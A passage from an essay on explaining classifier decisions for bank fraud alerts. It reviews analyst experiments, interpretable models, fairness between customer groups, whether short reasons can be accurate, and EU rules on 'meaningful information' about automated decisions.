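Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether reasons helped analysts review real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's classifier used 111 features, and analysts reviewed the payments with the least certain classifications. Three of these analysts took part in the experiment.

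The analysts worked first with the payment record alone, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed six features and came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees. Accuracy was 62.0% with the record alone, 51.0% with the score added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The researchers had chosen the sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent, so the analysts did little better than guessing with only the record and the score. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

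Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen. They made it more realistic by keeping the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and by letting analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague. They also increased the number of payments to 500 per condition and added two kinds of sham explanation, one that listed random features and another that listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

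Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the payment's value, to allow for fees and for the risk of attracting more thieves. A wrongly declined payment counted as 0.8 times its value, because some customers would pay another way and most would return. A correctly approved payment was worth four times its value, including future purchases. With every quantity in dollars:

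Revenue lost = (3 × frauds approved + 0.8 × honest payments declined) / (4 × all honest payments)

An analyst who approved everything would have an accuracy of 85%, higher than in any condition of the experiment. But if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, this analyst would lose about 13% of the revenue, more than in any condition.

| Information besides the payment record | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
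|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 s |

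The score saved the analysts about 28 seconds per payment. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalation, and escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness compared with the score alone, and they slowed the analysts down. The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with them. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with only the score and 36% of the time with LIME, although the LIME condition had the highest loss of revenue. With sham explanations made of random features, the analysts decided about as well as with real ones, but their confidence fell back to roughly its level with the score alone, so they could evidently tell sensible explanations from senseless ones.

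With only three analysts and about 75 frauds in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Even the fall in frauds caught from 49% to 38% could be due to chance. The stages also ran in a fixed order, so practice may have affected results in the later ones, and the analysts received no feedback that might have taught them to use the explanations. Still, the analysts were professionals doing their own job, and the comparison with random features makes this the most informative test of the group.

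### Why the second experiment found less

Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain from explanations in that experiment as significant. So the two experiments agree more than the later paper suggests, and neither shows that explanations improve decisions for an analyst who already has the score.

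They differ mainly on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The share of fraud in the sample could account for part of this. Suppose a strict analyst catches 50% of frauds and declines 20% of honest payments, while a lenient one catches 30% and declines 5%:

| | Accuracy if 50% are fraudulent | Accuracy if 15% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict analyst | 65.0% | 75.5% |
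| Lenient analyst | 62.5% | 85.3% |

The strict analyst does better on the balanced sample but worse on the realistic one. In the second experiment, the score made analysts more lenient, raising approvals from 71.7% to 80.8%. On a balanced sample, the same change might have looked like a loss of skill. Analysts who are used to seeing little fraud may also misjudge a sample that is half fraudulent.

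This can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts in the first experiment caught fewer frauds and declined more honest payments when they had the score. That condition covered only 200 payments, so chance may have played a part. The explanations in the first experiment appeared to make up for a drop in performance that did not occur in the second.

### Security centres and hospitals in 2025 and 2026

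The older studies tested lists of features with numbers or coloured bars. More recent ones have tested written reasons, counterfactuals and evidence gathered by a language model. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues first showed analysts SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret. The analysts later said written explanations helped them form an initial view of whether an alert deserved investigation. This evidence is the analysts' own account, without a comparison group.

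*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four displays in a simulated security centre. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each display. The counterfactual display let participants adjust details of the alert and see how the recommendation changed. The combined display showed a confidence bar, with a written reason that they could open.

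| Display | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Participants did much better with the combined display than with the confidence display, which is the closest condition to seeing only a score. This result is more encouraging than those of the fraud experiments, but it may not carry over to real work. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, generated the recommendations from a fixed template, so the reasons may have matched the recommendations better than an observer's reasons match a real classifier's output. The sample was small, as Rajhans acknowledges, and a session of 16 alerts can't show how well a display works when people are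 tired. Ndichu and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue partly by how far an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied work in a university's security centre for 14 months. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built a language-model assistant that collects evidence about an alert from logs and outside databases, then drafts a report. During the last four months, other analysts could choose to use the assistant, and they reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time.

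The time saving is based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The study had no control group, because a controlled experiment would have disrupted the centre, and the heaviest users may have been the analysts the assistant suited best. Reusing a report also doesn't prove that it was correct. The assistant investigates the alert rather than explaining the detector, so the study shows that collecting evidence is useful but doesn't show whether describing what the detector responded to would be.

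Recent clinical evidence is less encouraging, though it concerns advice on treatment rather than alerts. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers gave clinicians a recommended treatment, several options to consider or a set of options to avoid. None of these significantly changed the quality of clinicians' decisions compared with having no such advice.

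The newer studies present reasons in a form closer to what analysts now see, and some study them in daily work. But unlike the 2022 fraud experiment, the security and banking studies did not include sham reasons for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether people benefited from the content of the reasons or only from pausing to read them.

### How a plausible reason can support a false alert

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a different decision. A reason can encourage over-reliance by seeming to add evidence. Suppose the observer cites $1,900 of spending abroad and the analyst finds that spending in the card's history. The analyst has confirmed that the spending happened, but not that it was fraudulent. If that spending triggered the alert, an analyst who treats the alert and the reason as separate warnings counts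 the same fact twice.

An observer that must support every alert will also find something suspicious to say about honest customers. Suppose it gives a convincing reason for 18 of the bank's 20 true alerts and 72 of the 80 false ones:

P(fraud | convincing reason) = 18 / (18 + 72) = 20%

This is the same as the rate for all alerts, so the analyst should be no more suspicious after reading the reason. If the observer produced convincing reasons for only 24 of the false alerts, the figure would be 18/42, or 43%.

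In some experiments, people relied too much on explanations. Rajhans observed that novices tended to accept written reasons uncritically, while several professionals hesitated to trust them. Weerts and colleagues cite a study in which showing people a model's internal workings made them worse at spotting its mistakes on unusual cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations persuaded users to trust a biased model.

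The professional fraud analysts did not show this pattern. In both experiments, seeing explanations did not make them decline more honest payments than seeing the score alone, apart from a negligible 0.1-point rise with TreeInterpreter in the second. If anything, explanations made them more lenient. But those explanations marked features that lowered the score in green and features that raised it in red, so the analysts saw reasons both for and against suspecting fraud. Neither experiment tested an observer that lists only grounds for suspicion, which might affect analysts differently.

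### Designs that reduce over-reliance

One way to discourage over-reliance is to delay the classifier's verdict until the analyst has made a first judgement. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) note that cognitive forcing can also lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. Their system instead shows evidence for and against each kind of attack without recommending a verdict.

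A display can also let analysts test a reason. Participants in the Rajhans study were more accurate with adjustable counterfactuals (78%) than with written reasons (71%). The counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert, which would add only seven and a half minutes to the bank's 100 alerts, but participants found them considerably more tiring. Rajhans also recommends telling analysts what information the system lacks, such as training data on the type of device in question.

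Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used their assistant much more once its output was easy to verify. The assistant laid out its evidence as an analyst would and attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts may still not check the output, even when checking is easy.

The fraud analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggested showing how accurate similar explanations had been for past payments. The bank could do something similar by printing how many past alerts with the same reason turned out to be fraud, as in the petrol station example.

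### Where to look and whether to believe the alert

Singh and colleagues tested whether people classify network alerts better when a system selects a smaller set of features for them to examine. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified alerts using either the full set of features or the smaller set, with SHAP values shown in both cases. With the smaller set, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Participants rated their trust in the explanations slightly lower with the smaller set.

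Participants improved most on alerts that the classifier had wrongly flagged as attacks. None of the 13 participants judged such an alert correctly when shown all the features, but seven did when shown only the selection. Each condition included only one such alert, so this result could depend on the particular alerts used. Accuracy returned to 65.4% when participants could switch between the selection and the full set. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

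The system in this study removed information from the screen, while the explanations in the fraud experiments added to it, which may be why the system saved time and the explanations slowed people down. One of the fraud analysts said that explanations were useful for pointing to parts of the record, and the group suggested using them to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details came first. Pointing to details may also help a novice more than a professional who already knows where to look.

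A pointer can help the analyst even if it doesn't reflect why the classifier raised the alert. Suppose a suspicious terminal triggered the alert, but the observer tells the analyst to check the spending abroad. The analyst opens the list of foreign payments and notices two purchases made ten minutes apart in different cities, which is good evidence of fraud. If the list had contained nothing unusual, the analyst would have lost a minute or two. The risk is greater if the screen hides everything the observer did not select, because the analyst would then not see the terminal.

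A reason can also be given to justify an alert. An analyst who reads "The classifier flagged this payment because of the spending abroad" may then judge whether spending abroad is a good ground for the alert. If the reason is unfaithful, the analyst is judging something that didn't cause the alert. With the customer who has been on holiday for two weeks, the analyst sees the earlier hotel bills, concludes that the spending is harmless and closes the alert. But the terminal caused the alert, and if thieves are copying cards there, the analyst has dismissed a sound warning without examining it.

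The analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake, crediting the classifier with spotting suspicious spending when it was responding to a meaningless terminal code. Without a faithful reason, the analyst can't assess the classifier's grounds for an alert, though an alert with a faithful reason can still be wrong.

People can judge an alert without a faithful reason for it. A count of how often similar alerts proved fraudulent helps whatever the classifier responded to, because it is evidence about fraud. The random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would also help, but only as a second confidence score, which a green or red light could replace.

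The bank can word its alerts to reflect this difference. It can write "Check the spending abroad" if analysts who follow such advice find fraud faster or more often. It should write "Flagged because of the spending abroad" only if it has replaced that spending, rerun the classifier and confirmed that the spending caused the alert.

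## What a single reason leaves hidden

Even if the bank follows this rule and prints only reasons that the alert depended on, a cardholder can't tell from one reason how the classifier treats other people, or which other true reasons the bank could have printed instead. Some critics go further and argue that the bank shouldn't need an observer at all.

### Replacing the classifier

Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, responded to Norvig's proposal of a second system that explains the first. If a more explainable model can predict the outcome, he asked, why not use that model instead? Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, developed the objection into a dilemma:

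1. An observer explains a classifier with a simpler model that imitates it.
2. If the simpler model always matches the classifier, the bank can use the simpler model and drop the classifier.
3. If it doesn't always match, some of the explanations are wrong, and the analyst can't tell which.
4. Either way, the bank should not pair an opaque classifier with an observer.

Rudin considers an explanation model that agrees with the original classifier 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust them, and so can't trust the classifier either.

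The first premise is the weak point. It holds for a surrogate that imitates the whole classifier, but many reasons are not models. "If the customer had spent the same $1,900 at home, there would have been no alert" is true or false of one card and doesn't predict whether any other card would trigger an alert. The reasons for all 100 alerts could be true without together forming a program that could replace the classifier.

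In the earlier log, Turner's observer explained 70 alerts by large spending abroad and another 25 by purchases at home. A classifier that flagged every card fitting either reason would flag 5,193 cards instead of 100. Each reason was true of its card, but the observer chose it knowing that the card had already raised an alert.

Rudin's 90% fidelity figure also doesn't reliably indicate how many reasons are false. She points out that a surrogate can match a classifier's outputs while using completely different features, so far more than a tenth of its reasons could be false. But an observer that tests each reason and withholds those that fail could give far fewer false reasons than its surrogate's fidelity suggests.

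Some of Rudin's other objections don't depend on the first premise. A reason lists what counted towards an alert but not what the classifier never considered. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. At the bank, a customer may have phoned to say that she was going abroad. If the classifier doesn't receive notes of phone calls, the analyst needs to know that, and a reason about the customer's spending won't reveal it.

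The reply to the dilemma shows that an observer's reasons can be true, but it doesn't show that the bank needs an opaque classifier. That depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose by switching to a transparent one.

### Interpretable classifiers for alerts

An interpretable classifier is one whose computation a person can follow directly. Rudin calls it a myth that such classifiers are necessarily less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of card payments. According to her, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on power failures in New York, she found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and that being able to interpret the results and correct the data improved performance more.

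Three rules would probably be too few for fraud. A more flexible option is the generalized additive model with pairwise terms, which Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, recommend for problems with a moderate number of meaningful features. It calculates a score by adding a contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ f(j)(x(j)) + Σ f(i,j)(x(i), x(j))

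Each f is a curve or table that the program learns from data and that a person can inspect. Suppose the bank's version starts with a score of −4.0 and raises an alert at 1.0. Large spending abroad adds 1.5, a new country adds 0.5, and the combination adds 3.5, bringing the score to 1.5. The analyst can see that the alert needs both facts, which equal Shapley values would not reveal. This is a process explanation that requires no observer. The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) from Microsoft Research, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that its explanations of individual predictions are exact.

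Reading the terms can also expose a mistake before it does harm. Weld and Bansal describe a model of this type that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and counted asthma as lowering that risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in the training data because they had usually received prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who trusted the score might have sent a patient with asthma home untreated. Because the asthma term was visible, an expert could set it to zero.

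Recent comparisons on general tabular data favour Rudin's view, at least for the better interpretable models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports AUC on 40 datasets for EBM and for two opaque models built from many decision trees, LightGBM and XGBoost. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

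| | EBM | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC, all 40 datasets | 0.9188 | 0.9174 | 0.9168 |
| Mean AUC, 24 real-world datasets | 0.9080 | 0.9094 | 0.9079 |

EBM's overall lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets, and LightGBM is slightly ahead on real data. In the same comparison, two interpretable models that are more compact trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points, so a model that is easier to read may still be less accurate. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBM outperformed XGBoost at predicting quantities but still trailed the best opaque models.

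Simpler methods can fail badly. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression was close to XGBoost on some datasets, but on one its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 0.224, compared with XGBoost's 0.638. XNNTab, a neural network that its developers describe as fully interpretable, reached 0.634 on that dataset. It was within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets and 0.064 behind on the other.

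The bank would have to try several interpretable models on its own records to learn which works best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Dataset characteristics such as size or class imbalance didn't reliably predict which method would do best either.

Small differences in AUC can matter when fraud is rare. With 25 fraudulent and 9,975 legitimate payments, AUC compares 249,375 pairs of one fraudulent and one legitimate payment. LightGBM's lead of 0.0014 on real data would correspond to about 349 of them. If a single fraud dropped from ranking below 50 legitimate payments to ranking below 399, that would account for the whole difference, and the bank, which reviews only 100 payments, would miss it. Two models with almost the same AUC could therefore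 differ by several frauds caught at the bank's threshold, and the model with the lower AUC could catch more.

Evidence on actual alerts is scarce and old. *Designing for Interpretability and Adaptability by Using Weighted Averages* (Agarwal, De La Cruz and Hudson, 2018) describes an interpretable classifier, built at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, that predicts whether analysts would close a security alert or promote it for investigation. It was 96.6% accurate, compared with 97.4% for a random forest, an opaque combination of decision trees. On data about possibly malicious programs, the accuracies were 94.5% and 95.0%.

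These gaps are within the reported margins of error, but accuracy may again be the wrong measure. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, analysts had closed at least 96% of past alerts for nearly every feature listed. If that is typical, a program that closed every alert would have scored about as well as either model. The example is more useful for showing what can be read from such a model. The classifier had wrongly predicted that analysts would close the alert, and dates, such as the month, contributed most to that prediction. The researchers concluded that dates wouldn't help predict future attacks and removed them.

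A bank with its own tabular data therefore has good reason to try an interpretable classifier before it builds an observer, and to compare the two classifiers by how many frauds each catches in 100 alerts. But a classifier with many features is hard to read. The online retailer's classifier in the fraud experiments used 111, which form 6,105 possible pairs, and nobody would inspect them all. Weld and Bansal add that interpretable models perform much worse on text, images and sound, which can have millions of features. A bank that rents its classifier can't simply replace it, and Rudin notes that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple public model did the same work.

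### One true reason for two groups

Even a perfectly readable classifier doesn't show on its own whom it affects. In an example from Norvig, reported by TechCentral.ie, a lender refuses a loan and says the applicant didn't have enough collateral. That could be the right explanation, or the lender could have refused because of the applicant's skin colour.

In his example, the stated reason could be false, but the problem remains even if it is true. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's customers in group A and 1,000 in group B each spend over $1,700 abroad in a day. The classifier flags 100 of those in group A and 400 of those in group B. The bank gives all 500 the same reason, "Without the spending abroad, there would have been no alert", and confirms each time that removing the spending clears the alert.

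The difference arises because the classifier flags such spending only if the customer also lives in certain postcodes. In this example, 100 travellers in group A and 400 in group B live there. A different postcode would also have prevented the alert for all 500, but the observer reports only the spending. The classifier never receives the customer's group, so changing the group on a flagged record and rerunning the classifier would not change the result. No single reason or test of the group field would reveal the pattern.

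| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with over $1,700 spent abroad | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, all with the same true reason | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Fraudulent customers among those flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 20% | 20% |
| Honest customers flagged | 80 of 980 (8.2%) | 320 of 920 (34.8%) |

The lower rows assume that the classifier catches all fraud in both groups. Alerts are then equally reliable for both, and the bank could defend the classifier on that basis. But an honest traveller in group B is more than four times as likely to have a payment questioned. If only 20 of the flagged customers in group B were fraudulent, just 5% of that group's alerts would be right, and the bank would lose that defence too. The records can't settle which comparison matters most, because that is a question of fairness. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and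 Yampolskiy, 2021) lists an impossibility theorem about fairness among the trade-offs that mathematicians have proved.

To find the difference, an auditor needs records of customers the classifier didn't flag. A file of the 500 alerts and their reasons would show four times as many people from group B, but that could mean more people in group B travel. The auditor also needs to know, or estimate, which group each customer belongs to, and later whether each payment was fraudulent. The sample has to be large enough too. With 20 travellers from each group, the expected numbers of alerts are two and eight, a gap that chance could produce fairly often even if the true rates were closer. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap when there are 1,000 travellers from each group.

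An auditor who can query the classifier doesn't have to rely on the bank's own records. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) suggest submitting an independent set of cases and directly calculating fairness measures such as demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag an equal share of each group.

Aggregate records also leave something hidden, because they show a difference without showing its cause. Rudin discusses a well-known case in which the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate model can use race to imitate a program that never uses it. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS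 doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations. At the bank, the table shows the disparity, but someone still has to vary the postcode and rerun the classifier to find the cause.

Single reasons can't show discrimination, but they can help a customer correct a wrong record. When the totals reveal a disparity, tests on single cases can trace it.

### Who chooses the reason

In the last example, two reasons were true, and the observer printed the one that was less embarrassing for the bank. Bordt and colleagues argue that this problem arises wherever the person explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests. They call such a context adversarial and give the refused loan as an example. In a cooperative context, such as when a developer is looking for faults in a model, both sides want the most informative explanation.

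They first argue that a single prediction can have many explanations. They applied four attribution methods to the same prediction by a classifier that used 12 features to predict a person's income. One method ranked the first feature among the most important, while another ranked the ninth feature as the most important. For German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A lender that had to give only one could choose the one that was hardest to contest.

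The next premise, which Bordt and colleagues hold, is that a complicated black box generally has no unique true reason for its decision, so an examiner can't object that the lender chose the wrong one. The explanation can also depend on the choice of classifier. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions for a diabetes dataset, yet the SHAP values could differ even where the predictions agreed. A bank could defend either model as accurate, and the reasons it gave could depend on which one it chose.

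A recipient who sees only the output has no basis for objecting to it. Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy on a breast cancer dataset were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels. Researchers have also shown that people can make explanations look harmless when the underlying decisions are not.

Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar argument more abstractly. They divide the process among a decision maker, an explainer and a verifier, who accepts or rejects the decision after reading the explanation. The only perfectly correct explanation is the full record of the computation, which the verifier can't follow. Any shorter explanation is one of a set that all fit the decision, and the verifier can't tell which is accurate. The better a dishonest decision maker can predict the other two, the more it gains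 from this. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, and their verifier can't run tests.

The sketch does suggest one advantage of a separate observer. A decision maker that also writes the explanations can choose the decision and the explanation together, but if someone else runs the explainer, it has to predict what the explainer will find. Even as separate software, the bank's observer protects customers from a selective choice of reasons only if the people who configure it don't gain from that choice.

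The bank can be held accountable for the reasons it gives even if an alert has no unique true reason. Removing either the spending abroad or the postcode would have prevented the alert. Saying the same of the evening purchase would be false, and one query would show it. The bank can still choose which true reasons to give, but it can limit that choice by fixing the selection procedure before it sees any cases, or by listing every feature whose removal alone would clear the alert. In the two-group example, all 500 customers would have seen the postcode under the second rule.

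Bordt and colleagues would reply that enforcing such rules requires an examiner who can query the classifier, and that such an examiner should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. They are right about audits of discrimination, because an auditor learns more from the totals than from 500 copies of one sentence. But a customer who wants to contest an alert doesn't have that access and needs to know which fact to dispute. An auditor would check a sample of the printed reasons to find out whether the bank is telling its customers the truth.

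### Whether a short reason can be fully accurate

Selection wouldn't matter if the bank could give every customer a complete explanation that the customer could understand. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for certain decisions this is impossible even in principle:

1. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model itself but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
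2. Explaining a decision is therefore a kind of lossless compression, which shortens a file in such a way that the original can be recovered exactly.
3. No method of lossless compression shortens every file.
4. So for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

The third premise follows from counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one. A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same short version, so nobody could tell which was the original.

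Yampolskiy illustrates the argument with a neural network that assesses mortgage applications using 100 features. An explanation listing every feature and weight would be of little use. One naming only the top two would be inaccurate, he says, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

This argument treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. The statement "With $10,000 more income and everything else the same, you would have received the loan" mentions one feature and can be exactly true. The words "everything else the same" make clear that it depends on the other 99 features staying as they are. Nobody could reconstruct the network from that statement, but the applicant didn't ask for a description of the network. The second premise holds only if a reason has to preserve the whole model.

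If a classifier always gives the same output for the same record, a fully accurate reason for one decision never has to be longer than the record, because listing every fact in the record guarantees the output. With 20 yes-or-no features, that list has 20 entries. Specifying an arbitrary classifier takes 1,048,576 binary digits, one for each possible record, and the counting argument applies to that number.

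Even the reason for a single alert can be long if the classifier has no pattern. Suppose a classifier's decision for each of the 1,048,576 possible records of 20 yes-or-no features was set by a coin toss. A reason that leaves four features open guarantees an alert only if all 15 other combinations of those features also produce alerts, which has a probability of 1 in 32,768. There are 4,845 ways to choose the four features, so an alert has on average only 0.15 such reasons. For at least 85% of alerts, the shortest guarantee would therefore include 17 or more of the 20 features. Such a classifier would be useless for finding fraud. One that works on new payments must have picked up some regularities, and these often allow shorter reasons.

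A classifier might raise an alert whenever an odd number of 20 true-or-false facts about a card are true. Changing any one fact reverses its output, so no list shorter than all 20 facts guarantees an alert. In this unusual case, the rule can be explained in one sentence, but explaining an alert by facts about the card requires listing all 20.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) similarly distinguishes explaining a whole model from explaining one part of it. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. He also shows that an explanation limited to one region of inputs can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate there. Like Rudin, Rao defines an explanation as a function that imitates the model, so his first result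 applies to surrogates, not to statements about one card.

Yampolskiy's claims are narrower than his title suggests. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems in unrestricted domains, and he accepts that systems with a narrow task, such as playing noughts and crosses, can be explainable. In the later survey, he and Brcic mark unexplainability as not proven. They note that the argument treats an explanation as a proof and doesn't specify what the explanation's accuracy is measured against. Still, no set of short reasons can convey everything about a complex classifier, and the bank's reasons don't need to do so.

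### The standard set for people

Defenders of observers sometimes answer all these objections by pointing to human decision makers. Banks and courts accept reasons people give after the fact, though research on self-explanation suggests such reasons are sometimes wrong. Rejecting an observer's reasons seems unfair if they are no worse. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue similarly in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

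Peng argues that people accept a human's reason because there are ways to hold people accountable for their decisions, not because of what the reason reveals about the decision, as the comparison assumes. In 2017 he wrote that there was no general agreement on whether to blame a machine's decisions on the company that sells the system, the developers or the data scientists. A loan officer can lose her job for giving false reasons, but an observer system can't be penalized, so the bank has to name a person who is accountable for the reasons the system gives.

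Bordt and colleagues add that trust in a human expert grows over a long exchange, in which others can test her explanations and she has an incentive to give correct ones. Unlike an analyst who sees alerts from the same observer every day, a cardholder who receives one reason in ten years can't build up a record of how reliable the observer's explanations are.

People can also question a human about her reasons. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats this as the difference between accountability and merely providing information. An account has to be open to interrogation and challenge. A printed sentence about spending abroad gives the customer information but no chance to ask about it.

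Weld and Bansal accept that any simplified explanation may leave out important details, so they propose an interactive observer that answers follow-up questions until the user is satisfied. A user could ask for more detail about one type of case, see the training examples that most influenced the output, or change the input and see how the output changes. In one of their examples, a person objects that a court had overturned one of the drink-driving offences on his record. The system could then show the output for the corrected record.

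Research has found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. Suppose a bank flags a customer's card while she is on holiday, and the payment terminal she used caused the alert. If she asks why the bank flagged her card, the observer may cite the $1,900 she spent abroad. If she then asks why it didn't flag her the day before, when she spent $1,800 in the same town, the observer has to look for a difference other than large spending abroad, and the terminal is the obvious candidate to test. Her second question gets a better answer because she, not the bank, chose the comparison.

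Weld and Bansal sketched this system but did not test it on users. Because thieves could use it too, a bank might restrict open-ended questions to analysts and auditors, and let cardholders dispute only the facts on their own record. The customer could not learn how the classifier treats other groups by asking about her own card.

Scale is another reason to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. A faulty classifier applies the same fault to every customer, whereas a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants she sees. Bordt and colleagues make this point about a hidden bias in a system that decides tens of thousands of university admissions.

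Where the comparison with people does hold, it supports stricter checks on people as much as looser ones on machines. Norvig said that the refused applicant can't tell whether the stated reason is honest "whether it's by a human or by a machine". The bank can count its analysts' decisions by group just as it counts the classifier's alerts. If the analysts wrongly block half of the honest customers flagged in each group, they block 40 people in group A and 160 in group B. The difference comes entirely from the classifier, since the analysts treated both groups' alerts alike. The bank can see that only if it records the alerts and its analysts' decisions separately.

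## What the law requires a reason to contain

The bank can't always choose which true reason to give, because the EU, the US and the UK have rules on what a company must tell people about certain decisions. These rules cover refusals of credit more clearly than fraud alerts.

Suppose the bank also uses a classifier to decide credit card applications, approving those that score at least 0.60. It refuses a woman who earns $28,000 a year and has lived at her current address for four months. The observer, which learned from loan officers' old case notes, writes: "Your income is too low for the credit limit you requested." Her income is indeed low, and the bank's customers with low incomes miss more payments than others. But when the bank submits altered versions of her application, income turns out to have almost no effect:

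| Change to the application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | Refused |
| Income of $60,000 | 0.42 | Refused |
| Income of $100,000 | 0.42 | Refused |
| Three years at current address | 0.66 | Approved |

The income reason accurately describes the applicant but doesn't explain why the application was denied. An accurate explanation would be "With three years at your current address and everything else the same, we would have approved you", which states a fact about the applicant that changed the outcome.

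### The EU right to "meaningful information"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

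The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the meaning of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" to obtain her score, and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. It lost in 2019 but provided no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless found that the company had done enough.

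CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. In the expert's view, the company had to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, it should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court also saw clear signs that the company's account was wrong, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

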